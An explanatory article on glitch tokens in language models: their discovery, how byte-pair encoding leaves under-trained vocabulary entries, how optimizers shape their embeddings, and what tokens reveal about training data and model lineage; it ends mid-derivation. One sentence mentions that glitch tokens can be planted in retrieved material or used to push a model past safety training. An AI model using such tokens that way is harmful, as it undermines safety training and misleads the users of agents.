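# Glitch tokens and under-trained vocabulary entries: how they distort interpretability and weaken language models

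## What is a glitch token?

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that causes the model to fail at trivial tasks, such as repeating the entry. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), two researchers at the AI safety training programme SERI-MATS, came across it in January 2023 while sorting the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models into clusters of similar entries. A few odd strings kept appearing near the average of the whole set. They found little explanation online, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings. Over many attempts, it reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182".

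A few other people already knew of the string. In a Twitter thread of 2 February 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 wrongly answered "distribute", while text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, answered "disperse". These errors were consistent enough to help identify the model.

Rumbelow and Watkins then put each of the vocabulary's 50,257 entries into a request of the form "Please repeat back the string" and sent it to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The model repeated all but a few thousand. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to copy out the remaining entries in lists of fifty, which narrowed them to 374. They called 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned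 into "website", and "ignty", which it turned into "sovereignty".

Two checks count against the explanation that the strings were just hard to copy. For Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, reporters asked ChatGPT to repeat the near-match "TheNitroFan" and then "TheNitromeFan". It repeated the first correctly but turned the second into "182". In a more systematic check, described in the follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models a few examples of a string followed by its copy, then gave them a new string to copy. The models were GPT-J, an independent open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, and two sizes of GPT-2.

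| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, GPT-J copied every random string of letters and digits but failed on four out of five of the anomalous tokens. The failures therefore come from how the tokenizer encodes the text, not from the text being unfamiliar.

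By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer showed the fault, though davinci-instruct still did. Later models have their own glitch tokens. Willison (2025) linked to an exploration of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in which the same repetition test exposed " Nameeee", which the models mistook sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models where the problem persists.

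### How a tokenizer builds a vocabulary

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single bytes, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different and smaller collection of text.

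Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. BPE starts with single characters as units. It counts every adjacent pair of units in the text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary and counts again. The paper illustrates this with a text of four words (low, lowest, newer and wider), using a dot to mark the end of each word.

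| Step | Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| 1 | r + · → r· | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 2 | l + o → lo | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 3 | lo + w → low | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| 4 | e + r· → er· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

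Several pairs tie at two occurrences here, so the merge order is partly arbitrary. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower", which is not in the example text, becomes "low" and "er·". A model can copy nonsense because the tokenizer breaks an unknown string into short, common pieces, which the model reproduces one after another.

The only setting is the number of merges. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text. Merges depend only on frequency in the tokenizer's own data, so a username that appears often enough there can get its own entry. The tokenizer then no longer breaks that string into pieces. Wherever " SolidGoldMagikarp" occurs as a separate word, the model receives the single number 43,453.

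This procedure always produces the same sequence of tokens for a given text and tokenizer. This sequence is called the canonical tokenization, and small changes to the text can alter it completely. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", the name behind a library of icons, which one model receives as a single glitch token. The model describes the icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but describes a game about building forts when the space is removed.

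### From token to vector and back

A token's ID number carries no information by itself. The model uses it to look up a row in the input embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 small, this table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. The row is the token's input embedding, and the rest of the network receives nothing else about the token. The embedding does not explicitly list the token's letters, so a model can name the letters of "website" only if training has adjusted the vector and the layers that process it to make the spelling recoverable.

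The network's layers then transform these vectors step by step, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The result at the last position is the final hidden state, a vector $h$ from which the model predicts the next token. A second table supplies an output embedding $u_i$ for each vocabulary entry $i$; this table is the unembedding matrix. The score of entry $i$, its logit, is the dot product

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h$$

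and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

To repeat a token, a model needs adequate input and output embeddings for it. The input embedding must be distinctive enough for the layers to distinguish the token from others. The output embedding must match the resulting hidden state better than the output embeddings of about fifty thousand other tokens do. If either embedding is inadequate, the model fails to repeat the token, so a repetition test alone cannot show which one caused the failure.

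In some models, a token's input and output vectors are the same. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended using a single matrix for both, a design called tied embeddings. It improved the predictions of the recurrent networks they tested, and it saves a lot of space in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the embedding matrices make up over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small research model with separate matrices, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Smaller models are accordingly more likely to tie their embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as small and medium models that still do, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 as models that do not. In the Qwen3 family, models with up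 to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more use separate matrices.

A tied embedding matrix, which a model uses for both input and output, resembles an output embedding more than an input embedding. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model, after fitting a linear map between their vector spaces. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the untied output embeddings and 0.53 to the untied input embeddings. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.) This matters when comparing glitch-token results from GPT-2, which ties its embeddings, and GPT-J, which does not. The same under-trained token has one abnormal vector in GPT-2 and may have two in GPT-J, abnormal in different ways.

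### Under-trained is a cause, glitch is a behaviour

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation in their first post. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text, so some entries hardly appeared in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) turned this idea into a method for finding such entries. They call a token "under-trained" if it occurred rarely or never in the model's training data, and "untrained" only if there is clear evidence that it never occurred.

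Much of the literature treats "under-trained token" and "glitch token" as synonyms. Land and Bartolo's abstract defines glitch tokens by their near-absence from training. *Glitch Tokens*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong by Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), defines them by their anomalous output. Tang and colleagues also use behaviour, and in their experiments count any entry that the model cannot repeat, spell or count the letters of. The definitions overlap heavily because lack of training is the main known reason for the failures, but some tokens meet only the training definition and others only the behavioural one.

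Some tokens fail without being rare. AI21's Jamba model has a special marker that opens every text. The marker's embedding shows clear signs of training, yet Land and Bartolo could not get the model to produce it with a probability above roughly one in a hundred million, probably because the marker occurs only as input and the model never had to predict it during training. The "merely confused" tokens are a milder case. ChatGPT could easily write "bsite" inside a longer word and had trouble only when writing it alone. A model can also fail a letter-counting test on an ordinary word, because its input doesn't include the individual letters.

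A token can also be untrained without causing glitches. Cohere's Command R has more than 1,400 manually added emoji entries in its vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo found that all of them look clearly untrained. They are also unreachable, which means the tokenizer never produces them from ordinary text, so nobody can trigger a glitch by typing them in a prompt.

Both terms describe a token in a particular model. " SolidGoldMagikarp" met Land and Bartolo's threshold for a confirmed failure in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2. They attribute the larger number of such tokens in the models that borrowed the tokenizer to their training data being less similar to the text used to build it.

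Neither glitchiness nor rarity has a sharp cutoff. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow wrote of "degrees of glitchiness" and said they did not know where to draw the boundary. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, the LessWrong user Lao Mein counted only 13 occurrences of the anomalous " practition" in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Lao Mein also found that the fragment "ortunately" behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, while " volunte", a more frequent fragment, did not.

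The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 failing tokens in Llama 3 8B, but they tested only the 2% of entries with the most suspicious embeddings and counted a failure only when the right answer had a probability below 1%. Tang and colleagues ran their three tests on every entry of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has a vocabulary of the same size, and labelled 22,026 tokens as glitches. The models differ somewhat, but much of the fortyfold gap must come from the tests. The smaller figure is a better guide to how many entries were badly under-trained, and the larger one to how often the model makes errors on a single token.

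### Who runs into them

Glitch tokens can cause problems for researchers who study a model's internals and for people who deploy models. Researchers often multiply an internal vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers, an operation called vocabulary projection. A token with an abnormal output embedding can rank high in the resulting list for reasons unrelated to what the internal vector represents. People who deploy models do not control the text that comes in, and Tang and colleagues point to product names, database fields and code identifiers as places where a glitch token can turn up by accident. Land and Bartolo add that an attacker can plant such tokens in material that an AI agent retrieves, or use them to push a model past its safety training.

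## Why do vocabularies contain tokens that training never shows?

A vocabulary entry can end up under-trained either because its string rarely occurs in the training text or because the tokenizer encodes the string with other tokens when it does occur. Developers seldom prune the vocabulary, so a useless entry usually remains in the finished model.

### Different text for the tokenizer and the model

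A string that gets a vocabulary entry because it is frequent in the tokenizer's training data keeps that entry even if the developers leave the pages that made it frequent out of the model's training data.

Many of GPT-2's glitch tokens come from repetitive or machine-generated pages. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow traced " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several other usernames to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers. One member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, and is the likely source of the token " davidjl". "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" come from a shopping website's code, "ForgeModLoader" comes from Minecraft logs, and ten more tokens come from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. Another group, including "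 Leilan" and "Mechdragon", comes from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. This group seems to include サーティワン ("thirty-one"), from a promotion that gave the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins its own dungeon in the game.

These traces explain how the strings got into the vocabulary, but they don't prove that OpenAI left the pages out when it trained GPT-2. For *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, Lao Mein searched OpenWebText, the public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and found 9,468 occurrences of one token, a run of 64 alternating "Ã" and "Â" characters. All of them were in pages from archive.org, and on one page the run was 200,000 characters long. Lao Mein doubts that OpenAI excluded most of the glitch strings. A frequent token can still be poorly learned, since a model probably learns little from a run like this except to continue it.

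### Fragments that BPE leaves behind

BPE builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, BPE had to create " TheNitrome" (token 42,089) before it could build " TheNitromeFan" (token 42,090). Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses it for every " TheNitromeFan", so the shorter token appears in the model's input only where the text has " TheNitrome" without "Fan" after it.

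A fragment can therefore be rare as a token even though its string is common. The string " practition" occurs in every " practitioner", but GPT-2's vocabulary also contains " practitioner" and " practitioners", and the tokenizer nearly always uses those instead. The 13 occurrences of the " practition" token that Lao Mein found were mostly misspellings, forms of "practitioning" and words broken across lines. For example, the typo " practitionerr" becomes " practition" plus "err", because BPE applies merges in the order it learned them, and it learned "err" (number 8,056) long before " practitioner" (number 32,110).

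Token numbers help identify such fragments because BPE numbers its merges roughly from most to least frequent. If a fragment hardly ever occurs outside a longer string, the two have nearly the same count and BPE creates them in quick succession, as with " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan". Close numbers can also point to a common source. Watkins and Rumbelow had tentatively linked "natureconservancy" to a Canadian charity and "assetsadobe" to Adobe's design software. Lao Mein noted that the tokens are numbered 41,380 and 41,382, and concluded that both came from copies of the website nature.org.

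### A single document can be enough

BPE counts how often a pair occurs, regardless of how many documents it occurs in, so a single repetitive document can add tokens to the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo could trace such tokens in StarCoder2, an open code model, because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. Several of its long under-trained tokens came from one document that illustrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating "lorem ipsum" text without spaces. Another document, full of binary data encoded as letters and digits, produced "BjKPZFq". A source file with solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German. These attributions are firmer than those for GPT-2, which rest on web searches and a reconstruction of the data.

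### Manual additions, partial characters and configuration errors

Developers also add entries by hand. Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens, and many other models include unused markers so that people can adapt the model later without changing its tokenizer. Some entries that should be untrained do get trained. Land and Bartolo often found signs of training in the marker for a masked word, probably because code and tutorials about language models mention it in ordinary text. Developers can also add untrained entries when they extend a borrowed vocabulary. Alibaba enlarged OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary of about 100,000 entries to more than 150,000 for its Qwen models, and the additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text.

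Other dead entries are parts of characters. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, stores each character as one to four bytes. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, so a tokenizer that includes every byte starts with 13 useless entries. Merging bytes into longer tokens creates more. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found an apparently untrained five-byte token in gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. The token is the last five of the six bytes that encode the Chinese name for Macau (澳门) in UTF-8, E6 BE B3 E9 97 A8. BPE probably joined those five first and then added the missing byte, after which the tokenizer no longer used the fragment on its own. Finke suggested a more complicated explanation, that the token mixes two encodings to spell "border gate".

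Configuration errors can make an entry unreachable even when its string is common. Before merging, most tokenizers split text into word-like chunks that no merge can cross, a step called pre-tokenization. In Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi models, this step broke HTML tags into pieces, so the tokenizer never produced the special entries for whole tags. Google fixed Gemma after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. StableLM 2 uses a version of the GPT-4 vocabulary, but its developers chose to split numbers into single digits, which made all the multi-digit entries unreachable. Yi's vocabulary also contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because software dropped the backslash from "\n", the code for a line break.

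Some unreachable entries do appear in training. The tokenizer of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, yet many of them occurred in OLMo's training data. Land and Bartolo attribute this partly to a change in a software library, so the same vocabulary can encode text differently in different versions of the software.

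### Models that share a vocabulary

Several developers reused an existing vocabulary but trained on their own data, so Land and Bartolo could compare models with almost identical vocabularies. For each model, they tested about a thousand suspicious entries and confirmed an entry as under-trained if the model could almost never repeat it.

| Vocabulary | Model | Main training data | Confirmed tokens |
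|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's web text | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | Microsoft's own mixture | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | The Pile | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | The Pile | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | The Pile | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Dolma | 178 |

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the Pile, a large public text collection, and trained the model on the same collection. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on Dolma, another large public collection, and it has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-J was trained on the Pile but uses a borrowed vocabulary, and it has 20 times as many as GPT-NeoX. The problem therefore comes from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training data, rather than from either alone.

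The differences within the GPT-2 group are weaker evidence. GPT-2 ties its embeddings while GPT-J and Phi-2 do not, so Land and Bartolo had to use different measures to select the suspicious entries. Counts also vary between models from the same developer with the same vocabulary: 49 in GPT-2 Medium and 67 in GPT-2 XL, 306 in Cohere's Command R and 75 in the larger Command R+, 3,161 in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B. The threefold difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could therefore have several causes. The gap between Pythia 6.7B and OLMo v1.7 7B is harder to explain this way, since both models have separate input and output embeddings and are nearly the same size.

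The few under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found in GPT-NeoX include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are evidently pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". Training the tokenizer and the model on the same data removes most under-trained tokens but leaves merge fragments like these, because BPE produces them from any text.

### What a vocabulary shows about the tokenizer's data

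Developers often publish a tokenizer while keeping the training data secret, and the order of its merges contains a lot of information about the text behind it. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to estimate how much of each language, or of computer code, a tokenizer's data contained. Suppose category $i$ makes up a share $\alpha_i$ of the data, and pair $p$ occurs $c_{i,p}$ times in a sample of that category after the earlier merges. If BPE chose the pair $m$ at that point, it was the most frequent, so

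$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p.$$

In an invented example, a tokenizer is trained on a mixture of English and Python. The pair "t" + "h" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in the English sample and 10 times in the Python sample. A semicolon followed by a line break occurs 25 times per thousand characters in the Python and never in the English. If BPE merged the semicolon pair before "t" + "h", the Python share $a$ must satisfy $25a \ge 30(1-a) + 10a$, so it is at least two thirds. A tokenizer's merges give thousands of such limits, and Hayase and colleagues look for the shares that violate them least.

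On tokenizers with known training mixtures, the method's estimates had squared errors a hundred to a hundred thousand times smaller than those of simpler methods. Among commercial tokenizers, it estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on 99% English, GPT-3.5's on 63% code and GPT-4o's on 39% non-English text.

The larger share of other languages brought a lot of spam into GPT-4o's vocabulary. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes a press report that more than 90 of the vocabulary's 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites, with phrases about pornography, betting and lotteries. Chinese has no spaces between words, so pre-tokenization can leave a whole phrase in one chunk, and BPE can merge it into a single token if it recurs word for word. Unlike ordinary sentences, advertisements do recur word for word, so the longest tokens greatly overstate the share of spam in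 the training text. The report therefore doesn't support the blog's own comment that such phrases account for 90% of the language used to train the model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had a panel of experts label every GPT-4o token of more than two Chinese characters. The panel marked 773 as polluted, mostly gambling and adult content. Their share of these long tokens is unclear. The abstract gives more than 23% for pornography and gambling, while the results table gives 46.6% for all polluted tokens. The text mentions over 3,500 long tokens, but the table's percentages imply only about 1,660. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens, but it also had few long Chinese tokens of any kind; Llama 3's vocabulary, which contains nearly all of GPT-4's, has only about a hundred.

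Many of these tokens are also glitch tokens. GPT-4o correctly repeated only 54.2% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal Chinese tokens. But GPT-4 Turbo, whose tokenizer splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, correctly repeated every phrase in both groups.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how common a phrase was from its token number. They fitted a curve relating token number to frequency on public text collections, then tested it on mC4, a multilingual web collection. Using the curve, they estimated that 3.13% of mC4's Chinese text was polluted, while a manual check found 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they estimated that pages related to one adult-film actress, whose name is token 185,946, make up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and built a new vocabulary, her name became token 181,497.

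That agreement makes the figure plausible, but it depends on GPT-4o's data resembling the Pile. The method transferred badly to Dolma, where only 60–69% of token frequencies fell within the ranges predicted from other collections. The paper's finding that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好 ("hello") looks like a mistake. The two token numbers differ by less than 1.5%, so the fitted curve gives the tokens nearly equal frequencies. But the paper's formula multiplies frequency by length in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which accounts for almost all of the 2.6.

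All these estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer. OpenAI may have filtered out the spam before training the model, or trained it on a different collection, and neither would have changed the vocabulary.

### What embeddings show about the model's data

Training changes the embedding vectors of the tokens that occur in it, so a model's embeddings can show which tokens those were. Finke examined the embedding matrix of gpt-oss, which shares its ordinary vocabulary entries with GPT-4o and GPT-5. About 936 rows had very low norms (lengths), clustered around 2, and these probably belong to tokens that never occurred in training. They include reserved markers, unused bytes and the fragment of "Macau". The Chinese spam tokens were not among them, and several had unusually high norms, which suggests that they did occur in training.

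Norms depend on many details of training, as commenters on the post pointed out, so Finke also tested the models directly. He asked several GPT models, four times each, to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name their language. A model cannot see the characters inside a token, so it can translate the token reliably only if it learned the token's meaning in training. All the GPT models recognized a six-character phrase about watching explicit videos for free, but they failed on many other tokens. Claude 4, which Finke used as a control, answered correctly every time.

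A correct answer is good evidence that the token occurred in training, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, since a token may occur a few times without the model learning much about it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam appeared in the first, broad stage of GPT-4o's training but not in later stages. Finke's results fit that idea for the tokens the model recognized, but the others may never have occurred in training.

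Recognition of a token also doesn't show where the training text came from. Finke concludes that GPT-5 learned from phrases used on adult websites, but the phrases also appear on the code-sharing site GitHub, in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block. Tokens with more search results on GitHub tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448), though Finke notes that the phrases with more results may be more common everywhere.

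### Shared failures and model ancestry

Glitch tokens can also help identify the base model from which another model was trained. In February 2023, OpenAI offered several instruction-following models without making clear which base model each had started from. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct Models* (2023), the pseudonymous writer janus followed a proposal by a researcher known as JDP and prompted the models with glitch tokens. The errors of an instruction-following model correlated with those of its base model, so the later training had not erased them. For example, according to the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, the base model code-davinci-002 often gave both "distribute", ChatGPT's wrong answer for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and "disperse", that of text-davinci-002.

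The method is not very precise. One reader of janus's post pointed out that the method linked the base model babbage to text-davinci-001 more strongly than it linked ada to text-ada-001, although the names suggest that only the second pair is related.

Land and Bartolo applied a similar test to Mistral's commercial models. An early version of "medium" had leaked, and there were signs that Mistral had derived it from Meta's Llama 2 70B. The "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, while Mistral's "large" model failed on strings typical of Mistral's own smaller models. This supports the suspicion that "medium" was derived from Llama 2 but does not prove it. GPT-J and Phi-2 fail on some of the same tokens although neither was derived from the other, because they share a vocabulary and the training data of both lacked the relevant text. It is better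 evidence of shared weights when two models give the same wrong answer, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", because nothing in the vocabulary links the two strings.

People can use a tokenizer to identify a model's maker even without glitch tokens, because providers report how many tokens each request uses. The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) compares these counts to check whether an anonymous model was an early version of GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In August 2026, testers linked another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, to Z.ai. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* (2026) lists matching token counts among the clues, along with near-identical responses and similar handling of video. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai later confirmed the model was its own. Token counts alone would have pointed only to a family of models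 with the same tokenizer, which another developer could have borrowed.

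## What does training do to the vectors of a token it never shows?

An untrained token, one that never occurs in a model's training data, still has an input embedding and an output embedding. The output embedding changes at every training step, because the model scores its whole vocabulary for every prediction. The model uses the input embedding only when it reads the token, so that embedding never receives a learning signal. This difference explains much of the odd geometry of glitch tokens.

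### Every prediction pushes the output vector away

During training, the model predicts the next token, and the loss measures how wrong it was. If $t$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss is $L = -\log p_t$. Substituting the softmax formula gives

$$L = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A small increase in the logit $z_i$ changes the second term at the rate $p_i$. If $i$ is the correct token, it also changes the first term at the rate $-1$. Since $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, the gradient for the output embedding $u_i$ is

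$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Gradient descent moves each vector a small distance against its gradient, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,h$$

The correct token's vector moves towards the hidden state $h$, and all the others move away from it. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, and the first is correct. The first token's vector moves by $+0.124\,\eta h$, the second's by $-0.118\,\eta h$ and the third's by $-0.006\,\eta h$. Under plain gradient descent, these movements always add up to zero.

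An untrained token is never the correct one, so $y_i$ is always 0 and every step pushes its vector against the current hidden state. After many steps its vector is

$$u_i = u_i^{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_s p_i^{(s)} h^{(s)}$$

where $s$ counts the predictions. All untrained tokens face the same hidden states, and the model gives them similarly low probabilities, so the sum is nearly the same for each of them. Suppose two such vectors start at right angles, at (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and training subtracts (1, 1) from both. They end at (−0.9, −1) and (−1, −0.9), with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

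The pushes build up only if the hidden states share a component, since pushes in opposite directions cancel. Hidden states do share one, and untrained output vectors drift away from it. Land and Bartolo interpret this component as a constant that the model learns to include in its hidden states, which lets it give very negative logits to tokens that are never correct. They use the shared direction to search for under-trained tokens.

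With plain gradient descent, the push on a token's vector is proportional to the token's predicted probability $p_i$, so it weakens as that probability falls. When the probability is one in a million, a single occurrence as the correct token pulls the vector about as hard as a million ordinary predictions push it. The vector of a token that occurs even a few times can therefore end up in a different place from that of a token that never occurs. The optimizer developers use for language models changes this balance.

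### Rare tokens shift the whole vocabulary

Researchers studied the effect on rare words before glitch tokens were known. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He et al., 2019) reported that in models with tied embeddings, most token vectors end up pointing in roughly the same direction, within a narrow cone. This makes it harder for a model to distinguish tokens by direction.

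Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, traced the problem to rare tokens. They trained a small six-layer model on Wikipedia text. Early in training, the embeddings of the rarest 20% of tokens separated from the rest, and then the other embeddings began to degenerate too. To test whether the rare tokens caused this, they trained the model again with the rare embeddings frozen at their starting values. They scored how evenly the vectors were spread from 0 to 1, where 1 means no preferred direction, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

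| Measure | All embeddings trained | Rare embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness, frequent tokens | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Evenness, whole vocabulary | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 814 | 3,018 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 20.8 | 20.8 |

Freezing the rare embeddings largely removed the cone, but the model became much worse at predicting rare tokens because it could no longer learn anything about them. Yu and colleagues therefore split the gradient of a rare token into three parts: a pull from the contexts where the token is correct, a push from contexts where a common token is correct, and a push from contexts where another rare token is correct. The push from common tokens' contexts caused most of the harm. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times higher with this push than when the researchers blocked it.

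Their remedy weakens this push more for tokens that have occurred less often recently. In a language-modelling test, it cut perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity at 15.5. An untrained token has a count of zero, so the rule would completely block the push from common tokens' contexts and leave the vector closer to its random starting value.

### How Adam enlarges the push

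Yu and colleagues identified the harmful part of the gradient, but the gradients over the whole vocabulary still sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the average output vector therefore cannot move, however hard each prediction pushes the rare tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, explain the shift by the optimizer. Most developers train language models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter: $m$, the average gradient, and $v$, the average squared gradient. It then moves the parameter by

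$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rare tokens usually have small gradients and therefore a small $v$, so Adam magnifies their updates. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured, $v$ was roughly proportional to a token's frequency. A token 10,000 times rarer than another thus takes steps about 100 times as large for the same average gradient. The magnified pushes on rare tokens no longer cancel the pulls on common ones, and the average of the whole vocabulary drifts away from the origin.

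The proportionality cannot hold exactly for an untrained token, because its frequency is zero. With Adam, a parameter that receives the same gradient $g$ at every step has $m = g$ and $v = g^2$, so each step is almost exactly $\eta$ in size as long as $g$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a constant gradient of one millionth produces 99% of a full step. The updates to an untrained token's vector therefore don't shrink with the token's probability until the gradient is nearly as small as $\epsilon$.

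Real gradients vary from step to step. Components that change sign cancel in $m$ but still add to $v$, which makes their steps small. Only the part of the hidden state that stays the same can move the token's vector at close to full speed, so Adam also strengthens the shared direction.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested their explanation with a variant called Coupled Adam, which averages $v$ over the vocabulary and uses that average for every token's embedding. They trained pairs of models with GPT-2's tokenizer, tied embeddings and between 125 million and 760 million parameters. The mean vector was 63–82% as long as a typical vector with standard Adam, and 3% or less with Coupled Adam.

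Coupled Adam also reversed the relation between token frequency and vector length. Rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors with standard Adam (correlations of −0.47 to −0.66), but shorter ones with Coupled Adam (0.77 to 0.87) and with plain gradient descent with momentum (0.71 to 0.76). Because each pair of standard and Coupled Adam models differed only in how Adam updated the embeddings, this is strong evidence that Adam's scaling makes rare tokens' vectors long. However, the correlations cover the whole vocabulary and do not give the vector length of any particular untrained token.

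Coupled Adam did not improve every model. After 26 billion tokens of training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters predicted text slightly worse with it than without it (a loss of 2.448 instead of 2.433). After 105 billion tokens, the two versions were practically equal.

### The input vector can only decay

In a model with separate input and output matrices, the training loss does not depend on an untrained token's input embedding, because the model looks up only the rows for tokens in its input. The untrained token's row therefore has a gradient of exactly zero, and Adam's running averages for it stay at zero.

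The only thing that can change the row is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. In its usual form, with a decay rate $\lambda$, it multiplies a parameter by $1 - \eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps at a constant learning rate, an unused input embedding $e$ has become

$$e_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, e_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\, e_0$$

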